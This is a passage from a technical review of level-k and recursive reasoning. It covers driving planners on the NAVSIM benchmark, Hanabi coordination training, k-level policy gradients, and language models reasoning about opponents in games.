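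Each recorded scene also has only one outcome, so the networks have to infer from similar scenes how the driver would have responded if the other car had behaved differently.

### Cars that replay a recording

Ma and colleagues tested ReWAM on NAVSIM's 12,146 test scenes, recorded from real driving. *NAVSIM* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, left out scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed and direction. A planner sees the start of a scene and commits to one path for four seconds. Colliding with another road user or leaving the road usually gives a score of 0 for the scene. Otherwise, the score is a weighted average of progress (weight 5), keeping enough time before a possible collision (5) and comfort (2). A car that makes 80% of the possible progress and fully meets the other two criteria gets (5 × 0.8 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 92%. The human drivers average 94.8%.

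The other road users repeat their recorded movements for the whole four seconds, regardless of what the ego car does. ReWAM is meant to model how road users influence each other, but the benchmark can test only whether the ego car responds well to others, not whether they respond to it as ReWAM predicts.

Sometimes this penalises a correct prediction. Suppose the human driver in the recording waited at a narrow gap while the other car drove through. A planner might judge, perhaps rightly, that the other car would give way if the ego car moved first. On NAVSIM the other car drives through regardless, and the planner scores 0 for crashing. Repeating what the human did is always safe, because the recorded traffic already fits around it.

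A high NAVSIM score does not guarantee good driving in a simulator where mistakes accumulate and other drivers react, as the NAVSIM paper acknowledges. But the paper also reports a test of about 150 planners in a simulator where mistakes accumulate. The NAVSIM score agreed with the results much better than older measures based on distance from the human path, and the agreement hardly changed when reacting cars replaced replayed ones. NAVSIM is therefore a reasonable way to tell good planners from bad ones, but it is a poor test of ReWAM's central idea.

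### What the extra levels added

| | Overall score | No collision at fault | Enough time to a collision | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLaW (base model) | 89.1 | 99.0 | 96.7 | 81.3 |
| ReWAM, level 1 | 90.03 | 99.06 | 96.25 | 83.28 |
| Level 2 | 90.48 | 99.25 | 97.13 | 83.44 |
| Level 3 | 90.55 | 99.26 | 97.13 | 83.54 |
| Level 4 | 90.64 | 99.25 | 97.18 | 83.60 |
| Level 5 | 90.64 | 99.29 | 97.18 | 83.64 |

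Level 1 accounts for 0.93 of the 1.54 points that ReWAM gains over DriveLaW. Most of that comes from faster progress, and the level-1 car keeps enough time to a collision slightly less often than DriveLaW does. Level 2 adds 0.45 points, mainly by restoring that margin, as one would expect from a planner that better predicts where the other cars are going. Levels 3 and 4 together add 0.16 points, and level 5 adds nothing.

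The improvement from level 1 to level 2 is the best evidence that the hierarchy helps, but Ma and colleagues trained each higher level starting from the finished level-1 model, so the higher levels had more training as well as more depth. GameFormer's control would help separate the two effects by training the higher levels for just as long while hiding the other cars' motions from them.

ReWAM also has information that DriveLaW lacks, because its networks receive the current states of nearby road users from the dataset's annotations, while DriveLaW works from camera images. In a real car, a perception system would have to supply these states and would sometimes get them wrong. Giving DriveLaW the same annotations would show how much of the gain comes from this information.

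ReWAM scored 90.6, 0.2 points above ReWorld, the next best system in its comparison. When the designers of NAVSIM trained one model with three different random seeds, it scored 83.3, 84.0 and 84.4. Ma and colleagues do not report repeated runs, so ReWAM's 0.2-point lead could easily be due to chance. The differences between ReWAM's own levels are probably less noisy, because the higher levels share a starting point.

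Several planners outside that comparison had already scored higher. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, January 2026) reported scores from 93.1 to 94.6 and listed six other systems above 90.6. Its planner, DrivoR, proposes many paths and picks the one with the highest predicted NAVSIM score, having learned to predict scores from the benchmark's own scoring program. ReWAM does not train on the scoring program, so it is fairer to compare it with other systems that don't, but it is not the best planner on NAVSIM.

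### Where the gain comes from

Ma and colleagues divided the test scenes into five groups by how strongly the recorded road users interacted. They emphasise that the gain over DriveLaW is largest in the critical group. The "contribution" column below shows each gain multiplied by the group's share of scenes. DiffusionDrive is an earlier planner that imitates human paths.

| Interaction | Scenes | Gain over DriveLaW | Contribution to the overall gain | Gain over DiffusionDrive |
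|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,621 | 1.52 | 0.83 | 2.86 |
| Weak | 1,841 | 1.13 | 0.17 | 1.69 |
| Medium | 1,841 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 2.77 |
| Strong | 1,288 | 1.93 | 0.20 | 2.26 |
| Critical | 553 | 4.59 | 0.21 | 2.54 |

More than half of the overall gain comes from scenes without interaction, where responding to other drivers can hardly matter and extra training of the ego network is a more likely cause. If that training accounts for about 1.5 points in every group, about 3 points of the gain in the critical scenes remain, and they add only 0.14 to the overall score. The gain is also smallest in the medium group, so it doesn't rise steadily with interaction.

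The comparison with DiffusionDrive weakens the case further, because ReWAM's lead over it is slightly larger in scenes without interaction than in critical ones. DriveLaW, ReWAM's base model, is unusually weak in critical scenes, scoring 84.1 against DiffusionDrive's 86.2, so part of the 4.59-point gain may come from correcting that weakness.

The improvement in critical scenes does seem real, however. The collision subscore rose from 94.2 to 96.9, or about 15 fewer collisions in 553 scenes, and the car also made more progress. Better responses to other drivers could explain this, but so could knowing exactly where the nearby cars are.

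### A high score without seeing the traffic

A test from August 2026, a month before ReWAM, shows how little NAVSIM scores depend on reacting to traffic. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced the camera images used by the planner DrivoR with stored features from earlier drives within 20 metres of the same spot. These features could show the road layout and whether the place tends to be busy, but not which cars were there at that moment. DrivoR scored 91.1, half a point more than ReWAM.

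Löwens and colleagues found two main reasons. The planner knows its own speed and acceleration at the start, so if the human driver was already braking, it can keep braking. It also drives cautiously, which is usually enough to avoid a collision within four seconds. Because a planner can score above 90 without responding to any car it sees, ReWAM's 90.6 is weak evidence of interaction. The result does not mean that ReWAM ignores other cars, however, and DrivoR had the advantage of learning from the scoring program.

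The successor benchmark, NAVSIM v2, has cars that react, controlled by IDM. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) describes this setup and adds a second stage, which starts from several positions near where the tested car might end up. Across 83 planners, the two-stage scores explained about 80% of the variation in results from a full simulator, compared with 70% for a single stage. An IDM car only follows its lane and adjusts its speed to what is ahead, so it does not consider whether to let another car in. The planner without a view of the traffic still scored 45.0 on NAVSIM v2, against 46.7 with cameras.

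GameFormer had been tested with reacting cars in 2023, on the nuPlan benchmark. As *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) explains, nuPlan can either replay the recorded cars or control them with IDM. GameFormer scored 0.81 out of 1 with replayed cars and 0.84 with reacting ones. Two other learned planners did better overall, though Huang and colleagues had to shrink GameFormer to run it on the test server.

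The planner without a view of the traffic did much worse than the same planner with cameras in two tests where its mistakes affected what happened next. On Bench2Drive, which uses the CARLA simulator, it completed 9.5% of the routes, compared with 30.5% with cameras. In RealEngine, a simulator built from real scenes, it scored 28.1 against 53.8 when Löwens and colleagues inserted extra cars that forced it to react. In a third such test, HUGSIM-nuScenes, it scored almost as well as the camera version, 32.2 against 36.4, even though its drives lasted up to 56 seconds. Löwens and colleagues suggest this is because the routes there are mostly straight and simple.

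Ma and colleagues have not reported ReWAM's results on any of these tests. RealEngine also has 28 scenes in which two copies of the same planner meet, and the camera version of DrivoR scored 63.9 there, compared with 88.2 in ordinary driving. Testing ReWAM on those scenes would show whether one of two ReWAM cars would let the other go first, or whether they would crash or wait for each other, as two cars of equal level do in the two-car game.

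## Card games, general multi-agent learning and language models

Two drivers who meet at a narrow gap have to settle who goes first without ever having practised together. Researchers who train cooperating agents call this problem zero-shot coordination. They develop agents separately, then test how well they do when paired for the first time. Much of this work uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, made level-k training work there by changing one step of the training loop.

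### Hints and private conventions

Hanabi players build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, from 1 up to 5. Every card added to a stack earns a point, so a perfect game scores 25. The game is hard because players see everyone's cards except their own. They learn about their own cards from hints, which point out every card of one colour or one number in a hand. A hint uses up a token, and the team regains a token by discarding a card. The team loses a life when someone plays a card out of order, and it scores zero if it loses all three.

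Hints are scarce, so good players use each one to convey more than its literal content. Agents that learn by self-play do this too, but the meanings they settle on can be arbitrary. One pair might treat a hint about blue as an instruction to play the newest card, while another pair treats it as an instruction to discard the oldest. Both rules score well between partners who learned them together, but players from different pairs misread each other's hints.

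Cui and colleagues therefore score agents by cross-play. They run the same training five times from different random starting points and pair agents from different runs.

### Starting from random play

The level-0 player picks any legal move at random. Its hints reveal nothing about its intentions, so the level-1 player learns to rely only on the facts in a hint, for example that a certain card is a 1. The level-2 player's partner acts on those facts, so the level-2 player gains by pointing out cards that are ready to play. A level-3 player can then infer that a card is probably ready because its partner pointed it out. These conventions come from the rules of the game, so separate training runs should arrive at the same ones.

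Engineers who write right of way into a level-0 driver instead put the convention in at the start. A random level-0 driver would not solve the narrow-gap problem. In the two-car game, a random driver goes half the time, so Go is worth 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 3 = −3.5 and Yield is worth 0.5. A level-1 driver therefore yields, a level-2 driver goes, and two level-2 cars crash even if separate teams trained them to identical policies. Hanabi avoids this clash because the players take turns.

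### Training all the levels at once

The researchers who introduced zero-shot coordination in 2020 tried level-k training in Hanabi without success, training the levels one after another as the driving researchers do. Cui and colleagues compared this with training all five levels at once. In simultaneous training, each level runs on its own machine and starts by playing almost at random. At regular intervals, the machine sends its current policy to a central server and fetches the latest version of the level below. Each level trains for 24 hours under either method, so training all five takes five days in sequence but only one day simultaneously.

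Training the levels one after another produced the private conventions that the random start was meant to prevent. The level-5 player scored 22.8 with the level-4 player it had trained with, but only 17.0 with level-4 players from other runs. It lost all three lives in about 20% of games with these unfamiliar partners, compared with 0.4% with its own. In over 90% of these failures, the network wrongly gave a positive value to the fatal card and negative values to safe moves. When the levels trained together, the level-5 player scored 23.5 with its own partner and 23.2 with the others, and lost all three lives in 0.6% of games with the others.

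Cui and colleagues attribute the difference to changes in the partner during training. A level-5 player that practises with one finished partner can learn that partner's quirks. If the partner instead progresses from near-random to settled play over the same 24 hours, the player keeps only habits that work with many versions of it. A changing partner's moves also reveal less. When the researchers trained a network to form beliefs from a level-1 player's moves, its error was 1.58 for the finished player and 1.70 for a range of versions saved during training. Tang's merging drivers improved similarly when their traffic included older versions of themselves.

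Level-k drivers that learn by reinforcement also train one level at a time, against partners that have already finished training. Köprülü and Yıldız's merging drivers crashed far more often among drivers they had not trained with. Training the levels together would take no more computation and might reduce those crashes.

### What the final best response adds

The method trains one more learner alongside the five levels, and this learner becomes the finished player. Its partners are drawn from all the levels, mostly from the top two. Cui and colleagues expect it to adapt during a game because it has trained with several kinds of partner and can tell from a partner's moves which kind it faces.

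They tested each method with three unfamiliar partners. Two were trained by reinforcement learning: Color Bot, which tends to give hints about colours, and Rank Bot, which tends to give hints about numbers. The third, Clone Bot, stands in for human players and was trained to imitate the play in 208,974 games from the website Board Game Arena. The table gives average scores out of 25.

| Method | Same run | Cross-play | Color Bot | Rank Bot | Clone Bot |
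|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.1 | 21.8 | 4.1 | – | 8.6 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.1 | 23.8 | 21.8 | 14.5 | 16.0 |
| Levels trained in turn, level 5 | 17.0 | 17.2 | 14.8 | 12.4 | 13.0 |
| Levels trained together, level 5 | 22.3 | 22.1 | 17.2 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Levels trained together, plus best response | 23.4 | 23.3 | 17.6 | 17.0 | 16.6 |
| Cognitive hierarchy trained together, level 5 | 21.7 | 21.4 | 14.1 | 15.1 | 14.6 |

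Other-Play is a form of self-play that keeps agents from basing conventions on interchangeable features, such as which colour is which. The designer has to list these symmetries in advance. Off-belief learning trains agents to interpret a partner's past moves as if a fixed reference policy had made them, and it needs access to the game's simulator. The main practical advantage of level-k training is that it needs neither the list of symmetries nor access to the simulator.

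Training the levels together accounts for most of the improvement over training them in turn. The best response adds about one point in cross-play and 0.7 with Clone Bot, where it has the highest score in the table. Off-belief learning still scores higher in cross-play and much higher with Color Bot.

The cognitive hierarchy did worse than pure level-k. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the weak players in each level's mixture of partners. Even a level-5 player meets mostly low-level partners, whose hints are unreliable, so it has little reason to give or trust hints. A mixture helped the finished player but hurt performance when used to build the levels. Bouton and colleagues' merging drivers did well with a mixture at every level, perhaps because their level-0 cars already drove sensibly.

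### Playing with people

Agents trained by any of these methods score far lower with Clone Bot than with agents trained the same way. Clone Bot's mistakes may explain part of the gap, but human conventions probably explain much of it, because training that starts from random play leaves out the habits that people bring to the game. *The Convention Gap* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which some people played with an agent that read more into hints than their literal meaning. Of these people, 41% thought the agent was human, compared with 24% of those who played with a comparison agent.

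*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) built better stand-ins for human players by combining imitation of more than 100,000 human games with reinforcement learning, and released over 3,000 games for others to train on.

Researchers use cross-play between training runs as a proxy for whether agents written by different teams would cooperate well. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested this proxy by varying the details of the program that trains Other-Play agents for Yokai, another cooperative card game. Agents from the same program scored 4.89 together, and agents from different programs scored 4.85. The result is reassuring, though it covers only one method and one game.

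By November 2026, programs written by language models had outscored earlier methods in the card game Yokai. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write a program that could play with independently written partners, and to improve it by running test games between copies. With nine cards and perfect memory, programs by GPT-6 Astra scored 7.3 in cross-play, against 4.8 for Other-Play and 2.8 for level-4 off-belief learning. In the version where players can forget cards, programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 6.9, while pairs of people averaged 5.7 over only 25 games.

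For Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues also gave the models a written guide to the conventions that human players use. The resulting programs played better than earlier methods when paired with a bot that follows those conventions, but worse than the best trained agents when paired with their own kind. The researchers then trained agents by ordinary self-play, with a penalty for departing from the program's choices. These agents had the best scores both with that bot and with the stand-ins trained on human games, and they came close to the strongest methods in cross-play. Cornelisse and colleagues had used the same approach to keep self-play drivers close to human behaviour, with half an hour of recordings instead of a written guide.

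### Recursive reasoning in general multi-agent learning

*Modelling Bounded Rationality in Multi-Agent Interactions by Generalized Recursive Reasoning* (Wen et al., 2019) introduced generalised recursive reasoning, an early way to build recursive reasoning into general learning algorithms. The agent reasons when it chooses an action. A level-2 agent imagines its own level-0 action, the opponent's best response to it, and its own best response to that. It averages over all the actions it might have imagined, weighted by their probabilities. Its policy therefore includes the lower levels of reasoning, whereas a level-k driver learned its response in advance and has no model of the other driver while it drives.

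*K-level policy gradients* applies the recursion to the learning updates. Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters directly, in small steps that aim to raise its expected reward. When several agents learn at once, each usually computes its step against the others' current policies. But the others update at the same time, so each agent has adapted to policies that the others no longer use.

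Reddi, Tiboni and colleagues (2025), in *K-Level Policy Gradients for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let the agents revise their steps before taking them. Let θ be one agent's parameters, φ the parameters of all the others, η the size of the step, and J the agent's expected reward. In round k, the agent computes

θ⁽ᵏ⁾ = θ + η ∇J(θ, φ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾),

where ∇J is the direction in which J rises fastest when the agent changes its own parameters. The others' parameters are the ones they reached in round k−1. Every round starts again from the original θ, so the agent still moves only one step in total. More rounds change the direction of the step, not the number of steps.

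In their illustration, two agents try to meet on a flat plane. Suppose they stand 10 metres apart on an east-west line, each walks 4 metres at a time, and both currently head north. For simplicity, each can turn by any amount in one update. If each aims at the spot where the other would have ended up, both turn to 22° north of the line between them. But because both have turned, neither will reach the spot the other is aiming at. If they keep adjusting their aim to each other's new spot, the angle falls to 13°, then 9°, then 6°, and they end up walking straight toward each other.

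### What the theory and the tests establish

Reddi and colleagues prove that the rounds settle down if the steps are small enough. With n agents, the condition is

η < 1 / [L(n − 1)],

where L limits how strongly one agent's gradient can react to changes in the others' parameters. The bound on how much each round changes the result then shrinks by a factor of ηL(n − 1). With five agents, L = 1 and η = 0.1, that factor is 0.4. In the limit, each agent responds exactly to the policies that the others will have after their own updates.

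They also prove that, even with a limited number of rounds, the updates approach a local Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by a small change to its own policy. The proof assumes that the agents start close enough to the equilibrium, that the step sizes suit the shape of the rewards there, and that the gradients are exact. It does not determine which equilibrium is better when there are several. In the two-car game with separate roles, "main road first" and "side road first" would both be equilibria.

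In practice, the agents estimate their gradients from games they played before the update. One version of the method reweights this old data. If the other agents' revised policies make a recorded action 1.5 times as likely, that moment counts 1.5 times as much in the estimate.

The researchers added two rounds of reasoning (k = 2) to existing algorithms and trained each ten times per task. In a simulated version of StarCraft battles, the method matched or beat all the others on 9 of 11 maps. In a second StarCraft benchmark, it had the highest or joint highest success rate on all eight maps, and on two of the hardest it was the only method to win more than 5% of battles. It also matched or beat the others in four tasks where several agents control different joints of one simulated robot.

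Two rounds brought most of the benefit. Adding more rounds, up to five, gave only small further gains, except in one case where the agents needed more than two to find a better policy. The shrinking corrections in the proof plausibly explain the small gains. Running time grew roughly in proportion to k. All of these tasks are cooperative, and Reddi and colleagues leave competitive settings to future work.

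"Level" here counts rounds of revision within a single learning step. Ordinary policy-gradient learning is k = 1, and the revisions start from the agents' current policies rather than a fixed level-0 policy. The trained agents have no levels, so the method cannot produce simulated drivers with different reasoning depths. It is closer to self-play in which each learner anticipates the others' next update.

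### Prompting a language model to reason about others

A language model can reason about opponents in words, so researchers can prompt it to reason at a chosen depth without further training. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2024) did this in *K-Level Reasoning*. To choose a move at level 3, their program prompts the model in fresh sessions to predict what each opponent would do at level 2, which in turn requires predictions at level 1. Each session includes the public record of that opponent's earlier moves. A final session uses all the predictions to pick a move. At level 1, the model responds to the situation without predicting anyone's move, so level 3 involves two steps of thinking about others.

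In one experiment, GPT-4 played a ten-round game against four opponents in which each player tries to guess 0.8 of the average guess. With level-2 prompting, it won 65% of rounds on average across seven kinds of opponents. The best of the other prompting methods won 41%, and simply asking GPT-4 for a number won 18%. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, won 29% with level-2 prompting.

Prompting GPT-4 to reason more deeply also lowered its first-round guesses, as expected. A depth of d corresponds to an average guess of 50 × 0.8ᵈ. GPT-4 had a depth of 0.25 when asked directly, 1.18 with level-2 prompting and 1.89 with level-3 prompting. Zhang and colleagues compare the last figure with the 1.91 that an earlier study found for newspaper readers. The comparison is loose, because the readers aimed for two thirds of the average instead of 0.8, and people's depth in one type of game is a poor guide to their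 depth in another.

Level-k theory predicts that the best reply is one level above the opponent, so more depth should help only if the opponent also reasons more deeply. The win rates fit this prediction. Against opponents who answered directly, level-3 prompting won 77% of rounds and level-2 prompting won 82%. Against level-2 opponents, level 3 won 60% and level 2 won 52%. But each figure comes from about 100 rounds, so differences of 5 and 8 points could easily be chance.

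### Training a language model to predict its opponent

Unlike prompting, which leaves the model unchanged, *Strat-Reasoner* (He, Lai and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model, Qwen3-4B, with reinforcement learning. Before each move, the model writes down what it thinks the opponent intended with its last move, what the opponent expects the model to do now, what the model itself intends, and what the opponent will do next. The training program has access to the opponent's reasoning, so it can check the model's three beliefs about the opponent against what the opponent intended, expected and did. It rewards accurate beliefs as well as good results in the game.

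Scores on a scale of 100 rose from 58 to 80 in a small version of Hanabi and from about 70 to 90–94 in Kuhn poker, a very small poker game. GPT-5-mini, a larger commercial model, scored 86 in the Hanabi game and 78–87 in Kuhn poker. When He and colleagues kept the written beliefs but stopped rewarding their accuracy, the model did not beat the baseline methods in the Hanabi test, so accurate beliefs about the opponent were an important part of the training.

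Some of the skill carried over to games the model had not practised. Its score in a larger version of Hanabi rose from 56 to 69 with training. However, the model's reasoning always stops at what the opponent expects it to do. The training opponents also reason in the same format, so high accuracy may partly reflect familiarity with that kind of opponent.

Training on moves alone can improve a model's play without improving its understanding of the opponent. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) used a repeated game in which a hider and a seeker each choose one of two options, and the seeker wins if the choices match. The programmed opponents reason to a known depth and keep an explicit belief about the player, so the researchers can compare a model's guesses about them with the truth.

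Against an opponent that models a learning player, Qwen2.5-7B at first lost an average of 13.5 points over 50 rounds as seeker and 14.4 as hider. After fine-tuning on good moves, it gained 2.3 points as seeker and lost only 1.2 as hider. But when a version that also learned to write down its strategy estimated the chance of the opponent's next move, its error was 0.131, compared with 0.052 for always answering 50%, though this check covered only six recorded matches. Fine-tuning directly on the probabilities reduced the error to 0.010, but only when the model also received the opponent's type and settings. Without them, its error was 0.052 on a fresh set of matches, and further training on incomplete information reduced it to 0.034.

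GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, showed a similar gap without special training. It picked the best move in 67% of decisions on its own and in 96% when Xie and colleagues gave it the opponent's true belief. Asking it to write down its own estimate of that belief did not reliably help.

### How deeply current models reason

The usual guessing game is a poor measure of how deeply language models reason, because their training data probably includes decades of published results and they may give the level-2 number from memory. The structure of a game can also hide a model's level. *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (2025) used a two-player guessing game in which the smaller number always wins, so 0 is a safe answer whatever the opponent's level.

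Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, give another example from the negotiation game in the 2024 prompting study. In a simplified version, two players claim items from a pool. If one claims a certain share, the best reply is to claim the rest, and the best reply to that is to claim the original share. Level 2 therefore looks exactly like level 0, as in the two-car game.

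They designed four games in which every level up to at least 9 has its own move. In one, each player asks for a number of points from 50 to 70 and receives it. Asking for 2 less than the opponent earns 24 extra points, and asking for 1 less earns 8. Level-0 asks for 70, level-1 for 68, level-2 for 66, down to 50 at level 10. In another game, five players sit in a ring and the sequence of best responses is 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, which a model cannot continue by subtracting the same number each time.

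Four models played against opponents from level 0 to level 9. Depending on the condition, the model saw either a description of the opponent's depth or 30 of the opponent's past moves. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the model played exactly one level above its opponent.

| Game | Level described, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Level described, other three models | Past moves only, all four models |
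|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for 50 to 70 points | 49 | 89–91 | 81–91 |
| Ring of five players | 41 | 71–87 | 55–66 |
| Auction in which losers also pay | 54 | 88–93 | 10–18 |
| Dividing 20 points | 49 | 84–88 | 1–3 |

Given a description of the opponent, the other three models (Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro) could reason up to ten steps deep, while people typically reason one or two. From level 5 upward, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually stopped one level short, though it computed each best response correctly.

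Inferring the level from past moves was much harder, even though the moves contained enough information to identify it. The models did better when they reasoned in writing about what the opponent expected of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in 40% of such trials and 19% of the rest, but it reasoned this way in only 6% of trials. An automated driver at an intersection must also infer the other driver's level, because nobody tells it. The models tested are weaker than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which wrote the card-playing programs, so stronger models may already infer levels better.

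### Language models as stand-ins for people

Researchers also use language models to simulate human participants, which requires shallow and varied reasoning more than deep reasoning. *CHBench* (2025) fits level-k and Poisson cognitive-hierarchy models to the choices of language models, as economists do with people. Other results suggest that capable models reason more steps ahead than people do. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites a comparison in which leading models guessed around 18 on average in the two-thirds game (2.5 steps of reasoning), while people guess about 37 (0.7 steps).

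Teo tested the open model Qwen 2.5 in six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each model behaved like a player with a fixed level that depended on its size. In a ten-round game where four players contribute to a common pot, people start by giving about half their money and then give less as they see what others do. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose. They kept contributing as before even when they were told which round was the last, which would give people a reason to stop.

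Making the models' answers more random brought the spread of their choices closer to the human spread. But Teo concludes that the models lacked the process that produces the human spread, in which people reason to different depths and revise their beliefs. If a simulator filled a road with copies of one such model, somebody would therefore still have to assign the drivers their levels, as Li and colleagues did for their highway.
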